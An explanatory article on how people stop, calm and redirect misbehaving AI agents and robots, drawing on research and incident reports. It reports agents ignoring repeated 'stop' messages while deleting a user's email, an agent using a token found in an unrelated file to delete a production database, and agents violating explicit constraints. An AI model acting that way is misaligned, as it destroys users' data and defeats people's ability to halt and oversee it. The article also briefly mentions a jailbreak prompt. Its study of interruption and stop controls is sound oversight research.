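# Folk control techniques: how users stop, calm and redirect misbehaving AI systems

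## What is a folk control technique?

A folk control technique is a method that users discover and share for stopping, calming or redirecting an AI system, and that the developer did not design for that purpose. The most familiar is probably starting a new chat. For example, a user asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula and points out a mistake in the answer, but the chatbot apologizes and repeats the mistake. After a few rounds of this, the user opens a new chat and types the request again, and often the new answer doesn't contain the mistake.

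Developers added the new-chat button so that people could change the subject, but it also helps when a conversation has gone wrong, and experiments support this use. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that persisting with a confused model is ineffective, and it advises users to start again with the same information. Part of the benefit is luck, since language models generate text with some randomness and a second attempt may turn out better. The paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that early adopters already knew conversations could go wrong in this way.

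*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives a more specific reason. It distinguishes what people said in a conversation from the assistant's running interpretation of it. Suppose a traveller asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant takes this to mean before 6 p.m. The traveller can keep rejecting flights, but every new one will also be wrong because the misreading has ruled out the right one. Starting a new chat removes the misreading, but it also removes everything the assistant had understood correctly, and the same misreading may come back. Morosini and colleagues built a program that estimates which earlier interpretation was wrong and targets only that one for checking or removal. In free-form conversations, it needed 46 to 79 percent fewer additional turns to recover than the strongest method they compared it with.

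A designed control is one the developer supplies on purpose, such as a stop button, a setting, or a permission prompt that asks the user before the system acts. The same method can be a folk technique in one product and a designed control in another, so the label doesn't indicate how well it works. Starting afresh, for example, is a designed control in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which has a command for clearing the session. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to Claude Code, tells users to do this after two failed corrections, because by then failed attempts clutter the text the model is working from.

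### Aims and means

Stopping a system means ending something it is doing. Calming it means ending an agitated or looping state, where "agitated" describes only the output, whether or not any inner state lies behind it. Redirecting it means turning it back to what the user wants, as the new chat does. People use whatever means are available to do these things.

| Means | Example | Aim |
|---|---|---|
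| Words | Telling a chatbot that keeps apologising that no harm was done | Calm |
| Settings and files | Revoking an agent's access to a mailbox from the mail provider's account page | Halt |
| Surroundings | Putting a traffic cone on the bonnet of a driverless car | Halt |
| Power or physical force | Unplugging a smart speaker that will not go quiet | Halt |
| Help from outside | Pasting a faulty answer into a second chatbot and carrying its diagnosis back to the first | Redirect |

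A technique's means is usually a better guide than its aim to whether it will work. Words reach a language model as more text, and they have an effect only if the model's next output follows them. Pulling the plug doesn't depend on the software. A traffic cone falls between the two, because it works only if the car's sensors and programming are in good enough order to treat it as an obstacle.

### How an agent works, and where it can be stopped

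An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to pursue a goal a user gave it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the main cycle of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Ordinary software combines the user's request and some standing instructions into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for an action, such as listing the files in a folder. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A run is the work from the user's request until the agent finishes or someone stops it. Bolin notes that an agent could request hundreds of actions before handing control back to the user.

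A user can therefore intervene on the text or on the software, and the two work differently. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes designed controls for both. Pressing Esc cancels the action in progress, and the agent waits. Typing a correction and pressing Enter queues the message; if actions are running, the model receives it once they finish. Someone who types "stop" and presses Enter has therefore queued a message, while probably believing they cancelled the action. A typed instruction can also fail entirely, as in the OpenClaw inbox incident, when an agent carried on after its user had told it to stop. Delay matters because some actions cannot be undone. Claude Code can reverse its own file edits, but Anthropic warns that it cannot reverse actions on remote systems such as databases.

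A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at one time, and it has to hold the request, the replies and the result of every action. When the window is nearly full, the software replaces the earlier text with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. Anthropic says that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost this way, and recommends keeping lasting rules in a separate file that loads with every session. If a user starts a long run with "ask me before you delete anything", that instruction may no longer be in the model's context window a few hours later.

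An emergency stop is a different type of control that immediately brings a machine to a safe halt, whatever its software is doing. On factory equipment, it is typically a red button that cuts power to the motors. Software agents have no exact equivalent. The closest is killing the process or switching off the computer, but neither can recall a message the agent has already sent or stop an agent running on someone else's server.

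### Folk theories and repair

Most people who try to control an AI system know little about how it works, so they act on a folk theory, which is an informal belief about how it works. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates over an academic year, a total of 10,536 messages. When an answer left something out, students wrote that ChatGPT "forgot" it, which treats the omission as inattention. That theory may be wrong about the cause, but it suggests sensible remedies, such as rephrasing the request, supplying the missing detail or starting a new chat. Another student wrote "i said its A, so say that". Ammari and colleagues read this as a belief that the model is holding out and will give way under pressure, which is a less useful theory. However, the researchers infer these beliefs from wording,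 and a person who types "you forgot" may hold no theory and be speaking to the machine as they would to anyone.

The students were doing repair, the steps by which people in a conversation notice and fix a misunderstanding or error. Two people share this work, and "no, I meant Tuesday" normally settles the matter, but chatbot users have to do much of it themselves. The logs contain corrections of a single point, flat rejections followed by a restatement, and escalation like that just quoted. Many folk techniques for chatbots are repair moves like these, which explains why they feel natural even when used on a program.

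### Workarounds and the hospital barcode study

Some techniques, such as unplugging a speaker, are not conversational and are better described as workarounds. A workaround is a user's own way past an obstacle that a system puts between them and their goal. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) draws on about 300 articles, most of them about people at work, to describe how workarounds come about. A workaround requires an established way of doing something, a goal, a real or perceived obstacle, and the ability to think of an alternative and carry it out. The person weighs the drawbacks, benefits and risks of the possible alternatives, then either chooses one and acts on it or drops the idea. The consequences may also affect other people. Alter cites call-centre staff whose software required a full set of customer details before it would show an insurance quote. They typed in dummy data, which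 got the caller a quote but made the company's database less accurate.

This fits much of what people do with AI. When a system ignores "stop", for example, the user works around that obstacle by trying to unplug it, because that is the method they know. Alter adds that workarounds are more likely to create new problems when the people devising them don't understand the reason for the routine they are bypassing. That warning seems to apply to anyone improvising on a system as opaque as a language model.

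Alter's definition of a workaround only partly fits folk control techniques, though, so it would be unwise to rely much on the label. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) is an insider's account of a university project that wanted staff to be able to question a spending log through Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The log, which was projected to pass 35,000 rows a year for one faculty, was too big for the context window, so one of the authors wrote a script to condense it into summary files first. That is a workaround by Alter's definition, but nothing had misbehaved and nobody was regaining control. Alter's theory also covers only participants in a work system. It leaves out bystanders, people who are affected by an AI system but don't use it and have no account, app or interface for it. The person with the traffic cone is often a bystander. Ejnefjäll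 and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, also complain that researchers have applied the word to different phenomena, which puts some of the field's theoretical claims in doubt.

The stronger reason to borrow from this literature is its method. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied a safety system in which a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine's packaging, and a computer raises an alert if something does not match. They watched and shadowed nurses at two hospitals, interviewed 29 nurses along with pharmacists and managers, sat in on staff meetings, joined a formal analysis of how the process could fail, and reviewed a month of override logs from four hospitals covering 307,698 administrations of medicine. They catalogued 15 types of workaround with 31 probable causes. Nurses had gone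 ahead without a confirming scan for 10.3 percent of the medicines they recorded and for 4.2 percent of the patients.

Even the entries that look reckless had causes that somebody could fix. Nurses stuck spare copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts and their own belts, although the system was meant to confirm who was in the bed. They also muted alarms, and scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet once. Among the causes, some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms or had to stay plugged into a socket in the hall. Wristbands went missing, or patients chewed them. Alarms disturbed people who were trying to sleep. Some medicine barcodes would not scan because a label reminding nurses to scan them covered them up. The manufacturers changed hardware and software in response to some of the findings.

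Koppel and colleagues describe most of the limits of reading a catalogue this way. A single workaround can have many causes. Giving a medicine without scanning it was linked to 19 of the 31 causes, including short staffing and poor training, which redesigning a scanner would not fix. The study did not measure medication errors or harm, and the override figures do not show how common each workaround was. The nurses also knew they were being watched, although that would probably make them more careful. (A later Dutch study, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, used disguised observation.) The catalogue does not justify removing the scans, because over one year at the four hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to change what they were about to do.

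Knowing the faults does not get rid of them either. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review of qualitative research on these systems, still lists system design, materials and the work environment as themes that appeared only as barriers.

### Appropriation, and the edge of the subject

*Designing for Appropriation* (Dix, 2007) uses "appropriation" for the way people adapt technology to purposes its designers never envisaged, such as opening a paint tin with a screwdriver or emailing themselves a link instead of bookmarking it. Dix sees this as a good sign, because it shows that people are comfortable enough with a tool to make it their own. One of his examples is onCue, a desktop program that offered to look up any text a user copied. One enthusiast wanted to look up words that were not in any document, so he would open a blank file,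 type them, and copy them from there. He was proud of the trick. The designers had not foreseen it, and they added a type-in box in the next release.

Both readings seem right for AI systems, but in different cases. Starting a new chat is much like opening a blank file, a habit of comfortable users that a developer can watch and build on. Unplugging a speaker is harder to see that way, because people who resort to force have generally run out of other options. Koppel's question, what made this necessary, fits that case better. Dix makes an exception for safety-critical systems, where it can matter that people operate the system exactly as designed. For those he advises making the purpose of each control plain, since people will inevitably bypass controls they do not understand, and he gives Chernobyl as an example.

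Appropriation can also be used to subvert a system, which falls outside folk control. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce what its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse. It can closely resemble a folk control technique, because people use the same insistent wording, start over when the first attempt fails, and pass the prompts around. But people use folk control to regain control of a system that misbehaves, and jailbreaks to break a safety rule that is working. The logs that Ammari and colleagues studied contain mostly ordinary repair, but students in two conversations pasted in a jailbreak prompt that was going around, and the model declined. Refusals of harmless requests are harder to classify, because the user sees a malfunction where the developer may see caution. Rewording such a request is repair if it makes the harmless purpose clear, but not if it disguises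 the purpose.

### What counts as evidence

Knowledge of these techniques comes from sources of very uneven quality. Incident records are often detailed and are the main source for rare and serious cases, but they over-represent dramatic events and don't show how often the same trick worked without anyone recording it. Conversation logs capture what people typed, rather than what they remember typing, but they end when the user leaves. Ammari and colleagues found that students left after getting an answer they could not verify, and the researchers had to guess why. Interviews and first-person accounts give reasons, but only from one side, as with the office politics in Lee and colleagues' account.

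Only an experiment can show that a technique works better than doing nothing, or better than waiting and trying again, which is the comparison that matters when a system's output is partly random. Experiments, however, take place in more controlled settings than people's homes and offices. Koppel and colleagues ran no experiment, but they checked their sources against one another. They used the reasons nurses typed into the override logs to decide what to look for on the wards, then went back to ask the nurses about what they had seen.

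## How do people halt a software agent that ignores "stop"?

People usually halt such an agent from outside the conversation, by killing the program, cancelling its access to an account, or disconnecting the computer from the network. The best-known case dates from February 2026 and involves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, connect to their accounts and instruct through a chat app.

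### The OpenClaw inbox incident

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then gave it access to her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

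The real inbox was so much bigger that it triggered compaction, and Yue reported that her instruction got lost in the process. The agent still had a task involving old email, but no longer had the condition she had attached to it.

Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced her post on his blog and described her screenshots, which show when she sent each message. At 6:00 PM she asked what was going on and whether the agent could describe what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. A comment in one of them read "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a keep list, and another read "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

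Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there. When she later asked it what had happened, it replied that she had a right to be upset and that it would save her request as a permanent rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

It is less clear how much she lost. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an automated summary of news reports, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them.

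### Why a typed "stop" can fail

A typed "stop" works only if the software delivers it in time and the model's next output then follows it. Either step can fail.

Delivery of a "stop" message depends on how the software handles messages that arrive during a run. OpenClaw's *Command queue* documentation page defines four modes for handling them.

| Mode | What the software does with the message | Effect of writing "please leave my email alone" |
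|---|---|---|
| Steer | Passes it to the model at the next break between actions | Current actions finish first, and the model may or may not change course |
| Followup | Holds it until the run ends, then starts a new run for it | Arrives after the deleting is over |
| Collect | Holds it until the run ends, then combines it with other waiting messages | Arrives after the deleting is over, along with any other protests |
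| Interrupt | Aborts the run, then starts a new one with the message | Ends the run |

Followup and collect let someone add a second task without disturbing the first, but they cannot stop the first. With interrupt, a stop message would end the first task, but so would any passing remark, which is presumably why interrupt is not the default. The current default is steer.

Under steer, the wait depends on how the software runs the actions the model requests, since one reply can include several. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, if the software runs them one after another, it finishes the current action, skips the rest and passes on the waiting message. If it runs them in parallel, they all finish before the message reaches the model. Either way, an ordinary message doesn't interrupt an action that has already started, so it can't stop a command partway through a loop that deletes a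 thousand emails, which the queue treats as a single action. The comment about looping in Yue's screenshots suggests that her agent may have been running such a command.

The chat window can also mislead the sender. OpenClaw shows its typing indicator as soon as a message enters the queue, so the agent may appear to be answering a message that has not reached it. OpenClaw's developers warn that a message can be visible in the chat before the running agent has taken it in, and that queuing or steering a plain-language request to stop does not confirm that anything has stopped.

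Like OpenClaw, Claude Code queues typed corrections, and the programming platform Replit holds messages until the agent's current turn ends. Replit's *Message Queue* describes one control for moving a waiting message into the current turn and another for stopping the turn.

It is uncertain which of these delays, if any, affected Yue, because the published accounts do not give her queue mode or her version of OpenClaw. Collect mode was the default in an earlier version, but steer mode had replaced it by May 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Command queue*. In collect mode, her messages would have stayed in the queue until the agent finished deleting her emails. In steer mode, the model may have received them between commands and carried on anyway.

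It is quite possible for the agent to carry on anyway, because Yue's messages would have been competing with a summary about clearing old mail and the results of the agent's recent commands. "Do not do that" is also ambiguous if it arrives late, since "that" may refer to a command that has already finished.

Agents often break instructions they have received. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions with programming agents for points where the developer objected to what the agent had done. They kept 16,118 episodes that the logs supported, and two experts judged 93 percent of a sample of 200 to be genuine. The most common problem, in 38 percent of episodes, was the agent violating an explicit constraint. Some agents did so even after the developer had objected several times.

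A stop command avoids both problems, because the software recognises it and cancels the run without involving the model. Tom's Hardware reported that commenters told Yue OpenClaw already had such a command, the single word "stop". If they were right, "Stop don't do anything" would have worked without its last three words. OpenClaw now accepts a longer list of stop phrases.

### Killing the process, revoking access and cutting the network

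The methods that don't rely on the conversation each act on a different part of the system, so each leaves something different running.

| Method | What it ends | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Killing the process | The cycle of calling the model and carrying out its requests | Commands already running in the background; jobs on remote servers; the agent itself, if another program restarts it |
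| Revoking a password or token | Actions that need that credential | The agent, and everything it can reach with other credentials |
| Cutting the network | Calls to a remote model and to online services | Commands that work on local files; anything already under way on a remote server |

A token is a string of characters that lets a program into an account without a password. Changing the password does not always cancel existing tokens, so someone who wants to lock an agent out may have to revoke its token separately.

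For an agent on the user's own computer, killing the process is the most direct method, and it does not require knowing which accounts the agent can reach. The main limitation is that long commands the agent has left running in the background may continue after the agent is killed. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* advises users to ask the agent to kill these commands. An agent that ignores "stop" may ignore this request too, but users can also find and end the commands through the operating system.

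Yue could in principle have used her phone to revoke the agent's access to her mailbox through the mail provider's account page, instead of running to the Mac mini. But she would have had to find the right page while the agent was deleting her email, and the agent would still have had access to other accounts. Disconnecting the Mac mini from the internet would probably have worked too, since the email was held by an online service, but the agent might have resumed deleting email when the connection came back.

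Users have fewer options when the agent runs on its developer's servers. Closing the browser or unplugging the router disconnects only the user, and the agent may keep running. The user can still press the developer's stop button or revoke the agent's access. For an agent running on the user's own computer, it seems sensible to kill the process first, which is quick, and then revoke its credentials, which limits what any leftover command can do.

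### How delay turns into damage

The damage an agent does after someone notices the problem is roughly its rate of action multiplied by the delay before the stop takes effect:

damage after noticing = rate × delay

Suppose an agent deletes two emails per second. A user with a working stop button in front of them might take five seconds to press it and lose 10 more emails. If they instead type a message that waits a minute for the current command to finish, they lose 120. If they run to another room and kill the process, which takes three minutes, they lose 360. Halving the agent's speed would halve each of these losses, as would halving the time it takes to stop it.

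The formula leaves out whatever happens before anyone notices, and a fast agent can do all its damage in that time. In April 2026, Cursor, a programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Jer Crane, the founder, wrote that a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, deleted the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. The outage lasted about 30 hours.

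Nobody could probably have stopped this deletion by reacting to it. A person watching the screen would have had to read the command, understand it and reach a control within nine seconds. Even then, killing the agent might have achieved nothing, because Railway had already received the request. By the time the damage was noticeable, there was nothing left to delete, so stopping the agent would have prevented almost no further harm.

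Revoking only the credentials meant for the agent would also have left it with access. VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that the agent was working on a task in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. When its credentials did not match, it used a Railway token it found in an unrelated file.

Railway restored PocketOS's data after the deletion and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Such a delay gives people two days to notice a deletion that takes an agent seconds, which helps them more than a better stop button could. But it only covers deletions on services that offer it, and there is no equivalent for a sent email or a completed payment.

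*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from 695 incidents, including the one in which Replit's agent deleted a founder's database during a code freeze. The paper argues that what a person can stop or undo depends on how much the agent completes between points where a human is involved, as well as on the underlying model.

### How often people interrupt agents

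Most interruptions are less dramatic than Yue's. The largest body of data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed Claude Code use by each user's number of past sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts it. People with about 10 sessions interrupted in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent.

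Experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. Newer users let it act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from checking each action before it happens to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. The company acknowledges that there may be other explanations, since experienced users may take on harder tasks and Claude Code asks for approval by default, which pushes beginners towards checking each action.

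If Anthropic's interpretation is right, people depend more on being able to stop an agent as they get used to it. Yue's case fits this, since she had come to trust the agent after weeks of good results on a test inbox.

Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent of cases, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Another 7 percent came from people who already had enough help to continue alone, and 5 percent from people who had changed their requirements. People therefore interrupt agents more often to redirect them than to halt misbehavior.

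Newer figures from outside the company are broadly similar. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, and let it finish and then objected in 45.7 percent. The interruption rate was steady over time and varied little with how much of the code the agent wrote.

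The two studies disagree about how often the agent stops on its own. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3 percent of turns, less often than people interrupted it. Their sample consists of early adopters working on public projects, and the two teams may have counted questions differently, so it is too early to say which figure is typical. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the agent to pause before doing something drastic.

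In both datasets, users also usually had little time to step in. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and about 20 seconds in the other. Only one turn in a thousand ran longer than about 45 minutes in Anthropic's data and about 55 minutes in the other. In a typical turn, a user who takes half a minute to react has missed most or all of the work. In the longest turns, the user may well be doing something else when the trouble starts.

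Tang and colleagues studied how problems ended, using sessions that partly overlap with an earlier release of SWE-chat. Only 9 percent of their episodes had a visible resolution, and 91 percent of those required the user to correct the agent explicitly. The 91 percent figure probably overstates how much agents depend on correction, because the researchers counted a problem only if the developer objected to it, which excludes mistakes that agents fixed before anyone complained. About 90 percent of episodes wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage, so cases like PocketOS are unusual even among failures.

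These studies count attempts to interrupt, and a count of attempts says little about how quickly the agents stopped.

### How models respond to an interruption

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested how models that write out their reasoning before answering respond to interruptions. They gave the models mathematics and programming problems, cut the reasoning off at points between 10 and 90 percent of its normal length, and inserted one of three things: a marker that closed the reasoning section so that the model had to answer, a request to hurry, or a correction to the problem.

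All three caused trouble. When cut off early on harder problems, some models kept reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its usual length. In programming tasks, the extra reasoning appeared in code comments. When asked to hurry, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy on the harder problems fell by up to 30 percent.

Corrections did the most harm, reducing accuracy by up to 60 percent when they came late. In many of the failures, the model's reasoning contained doubts about whether the correction was right, and the model then continued with the original problem. Wu and colleagues reduced this by adding a short note, written as if by the model, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. The note solved the problem on two easier sets of mathematics questions, but only partly on harder ones. The fix is more useful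 to developers than to users, who normally cannot insert text in the model's voice.

The study is limited as evidence about agents because its tasks involved no actions. The researchers expect the same problems to appear in agents, but they did not test that. The models were also mostly small and openly available, because commercial providers do not let outsiders interrupt a model's reasoning midway.

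In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 165 tasks using working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. A simulated user interrupted 60 percent of the way through each task to add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a detail. When the user added a requirement, agents running Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55 percent of tasks within 30 further actions. The weakest of the six models, Mistral Large 3, completed about 23 percent. Most of the successes came within the first ten actions after the interruption, so an agent that has not adjusted by then probably won't.

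In one of their examples, an agent accepted a correction without acting on it. The task was to compare walking and driving times to a university, and the user added a new starting point partway through. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the form on the map page, so the agent reported times for the wrong journey. Similarly, an agent told to "stop" could agree while a background command keeps running. Checking the inbox or the list of running processes is safer than relying on the agent's reply.

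Interruptions rarely ruined a task that was going well. When the user added a requirement, the interruption caused between one and five of the 165 tasks to fail, depending on the model. Users therefore have little reason to avoid interrupting an agent for ordinary redirection. But in every case the user wanted the agent to continue with a better version of the task. Neither this experiment nor Wu's measures how an agent responds to a plain "stop" while it is doing harm, which is what someone in Yue's position would want to know.

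Newer models still have difficulty when users edit the code during a task. *SWE-Touch* (2026) simulated such edits. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10.0 points lower with the edits, despite making 9.9 more tool calls. On another set, SWE-Bench Pro, the edits made no difference to its score. GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.7 Max showed the opposite pattern, so a good result on one set of tasks is weak evidence that a model copes with interference in general.

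At least one developer now tests for this before release. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists an evaluation of how well its model handles interruptions and user feedback during a run, and another of whether it refrains from editing code when the user only asks a question.

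## How do people stop a robot or smart device with no obvious off switch?

People usually grab the machine, look for the app or remote that controls it, or pull the plug if it has one. Unplugging a smart speaker doesn't harm it, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright and may fall on anyone who cuts its power while holding it.

### The dancing robot at Haidilao

Haidilao, a Chinese hot pot chain, has a humanoid robot that dances and greets customers at its restaurant in Cupertino, California. In a video that spread in March 2026, the robot danced against a table and its hands sent chopsticks and sauce flying. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes one employee struggling to pull it away before two more joined in. The robot kept marching in place while all three held it. The American Bazaar reports that they held it by a strap on its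 neck.

Ngo (2026) reports in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* that one of the three was also trying to open the robot's control app, and that all of them had to duck its arms repeatedly. An employee later said the only consequence was some spilled sauce. It could have been worse, since the restaurant serves very hot soup.

The employee said someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance than usual. Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control", and that staff had moved it closer to the table than usual at a guest's request. The two accounts can both be true, since someone could have picked the wrong dance for a robot that was already too close to the table, and neither involves a fault in the machine. OECD's *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California*, an automated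 summary, still lists the robot among those that "malfunctioned or were improperly operated", because staff had to restrain it.

### What the emergency stop would have done

The robot appears to be an X2, made by the Chinese company AgiBot. Joanna Stern, a technology analyst at NBC News, said that such a robot should have a kill switch but that the staff did not seem to know how to use it.

AgiBot's manual for the X2 describes an emergency stop that the operator triggers by pressing L1, R1 and Create at once on the remote, a PlayStation 5 controller. In the phone app, the operator taps a button in the upper-left corner and then confirms. The manual shows no emergency stop on the robot itself. The battery has a power button on its back, but switching off takes a short press and then a long one of about five seconds, which would be hard to manage on a robot that is swinging its arms.

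Someone who has not practised the three-button combination is unlikely to find it by luck. Create and L1 are also part of the combination that makes the robot wave its left arm. The confirmation step in the app prevents accidental collapses, but it slows down a person with one hand on the phone and the other on the robot.

It is not clear how the staff turned the robot off. KTVU reports only that they deactivated it and that it froze in the middle of a dance move. If the robot was an X2, the staff may well have stopped it without using the emergency stop, which releases all the joints at once. The robot then slowly collapses, according to one part of the manual, or falls over, according to another. A frozen pose fits better with a different mode, which locks the joints where they are, or with someone ending the dance from the app.

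*The robot didn’t go rogue*, a TechCentral.ie column about the incident, argues for an obvious red button. A social media user with years of factory experience, quoted by The American Bazaar, suggested putting one on the robot's head. The user added that the button would only need to put the robot on standby, not cut the power.

### Why grabbing or switching off a balancing robot is risky

A humanoid has small feet and carries much of its weight high up. It stays upright because its software keeps measuring the body's tilt and correcting it by changing the force in the joints or taking a step. Without power, the corrections stop and the joints go slack. AgiBot warns that even a flat battery can make the X2 collapse.

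A rough calculation shows how much energy a fall involves. The energy released when a mass *m* drops through a height *h* is

E = m × g × h

where *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, is about 9.8 metres per second squared. The X2 weighs about 35 kilograms and stands 1.31 metres tall. If its centre of mass is halfway up and drops to the floor, the fall releases about 35 × 9.8 × 0.65, or 220 joules. A 10-kilogram weight dropped from a little over two metres releases about the same. The joints would absorb some of this in a slow collapse, and a person underneath would not take all of the rest, but it is a serious blow for a small child.

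Holding the robot is difficult for a related reason. The software corrects for a pull as it does for any other disturbance. According to the manual, the X2's joints strongly resist being moved in standing mode, and the robot returns to its posture. In walking mode it keeps its balance against moderate pushes. This would explain how three adults could struggle with a machine that weighs about as much as a ten-year-old.

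| What people do | How the robot responds | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold it | It resists or takes steps to keep its balance | Blows from the arms; fingers caught in the joints |
| Lift it | The feet lose the ground that the balancing software relies on | Unpredictable leg movements |
| Tip it | It steps to recover until it no longer can, then falls | A fall onto someone; limbs that keep moving on the floor |
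| Cut its power | The joints go slack | A collapse onto whoever is holding it |

AgiBot prohibits people from directly intervening in the robot's movements while it is running, and recommends that they stay at least a metre away. It also warns operators who are shutting down the X2 on a hoist not to lift both of the robot's feet off the ground before changing modes, because this could damage the robot or injure someone. The neck is also a poor place to attach a strap for pulling, because the same force tips a body over more easily the higher up it acts.

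The X2 can't be unplugged because it runs on a battery, which lasts for about two hours of walking. In a case like Haidilao's, it is probably safer to move the diners and the soup out of reach first, and then either stop the dance from the remote or let it finish. Dragging the robot back did help, though, because a robot dancing on an empty floor is much less of a problem than one dancing next to a table.

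### Why factory emergency stops don't transfer well

A typical factory robot arm is bolted to the floor, and springs clamp brakes onto its joints when the power goes off, so cutting the power holds the arm in place. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows an emergency stop either to cut power to the motors immediately or to use the motors to slow the machine down before cutting the power. The second method suits machinery that would do damage if it stopped abruptly. Fences often keep people out of the arm's reach.

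After an emergency stop, people may have to release the brakes before they can move the robot. A manual for one industrial robot, on the document-sharing site ManualsHive (2022), explains how to release the brake and move the robot by hand if the stop leaves it wedged between obstacles. AgiBot's manual for the G2, which has a wheeled base, tells users to activate the emergency stop before maintenance so that the robot cannot move, but its manual for the X2 tells them not to use the emergency stop unless there is an emergency.

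Adding brakes to a legged robot would not solve the problem, because if the joints lock mid-step, the robot is left balanced on one foot and topples. Designers have to get the body to the ground somehow, and every method has a drawback.

One way to stop a robot is to make its joints resist movement as they give way, so that it sinks. The X2 has this mode, which AgiBot calls damping, on a separate button combination. The South Korean company Rainbow Robotics uses the same idea in its four-legged RBQ, with a physical button for it on the robot's rear. Four legs make this easier because the body is low and has a wide base. But Rainbow Robotics tells users to allow for a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground, and more on slopes, so the robot could still hit anyone closer than that when the button is pressed.

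A robot can also lower itself. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a new humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. This looks like a sensible precaution rather than fear, since a kneeling robot has less far to fall. But kneeling requires power and working sensors and software, and an emergency stop is for when one of those has failed. A legged robot probably needs both, with kneeling as the normal response and an emergency stop that lets it collapse as a last resort.

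There is little settled guidance on how to stop a robot or smart device with no obvious off switch. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards have been slow to adapt to the technology. Individual makers have taken their own approaches. One in California publishes which parts of its robot to damage to stop it, according to *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026).

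### Malfunction, operator error or the wrong place

Whether a better stop would help depends on what has gone wrong, and news reports about robots "going rogue" tend to blur this.

During a test in Shaoxing, China, on 7 September 2026, a malfunctioning humanoid kicked the remote out of its operator's hand. The operator dodged a second kick and was unhurt. The developers blamed the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor, according to RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet, so its account should be treated with some caution, but the case shows an obvious weakness in putting the emergency stop on a handheld remote. A malfunction may also affect the software that carries out the stop command. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026)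 lists robots that crashed into barriers or thrashed about after technical failures. A stop that works independently of the robot's main computer makes sense for cases like these.

Operator error, such as starting the wrong dance, is easier to deal with. The robot is still following commands, so an ordinary "end this routine" button would be enough, as long as the person nearest the robot knows where the button is.

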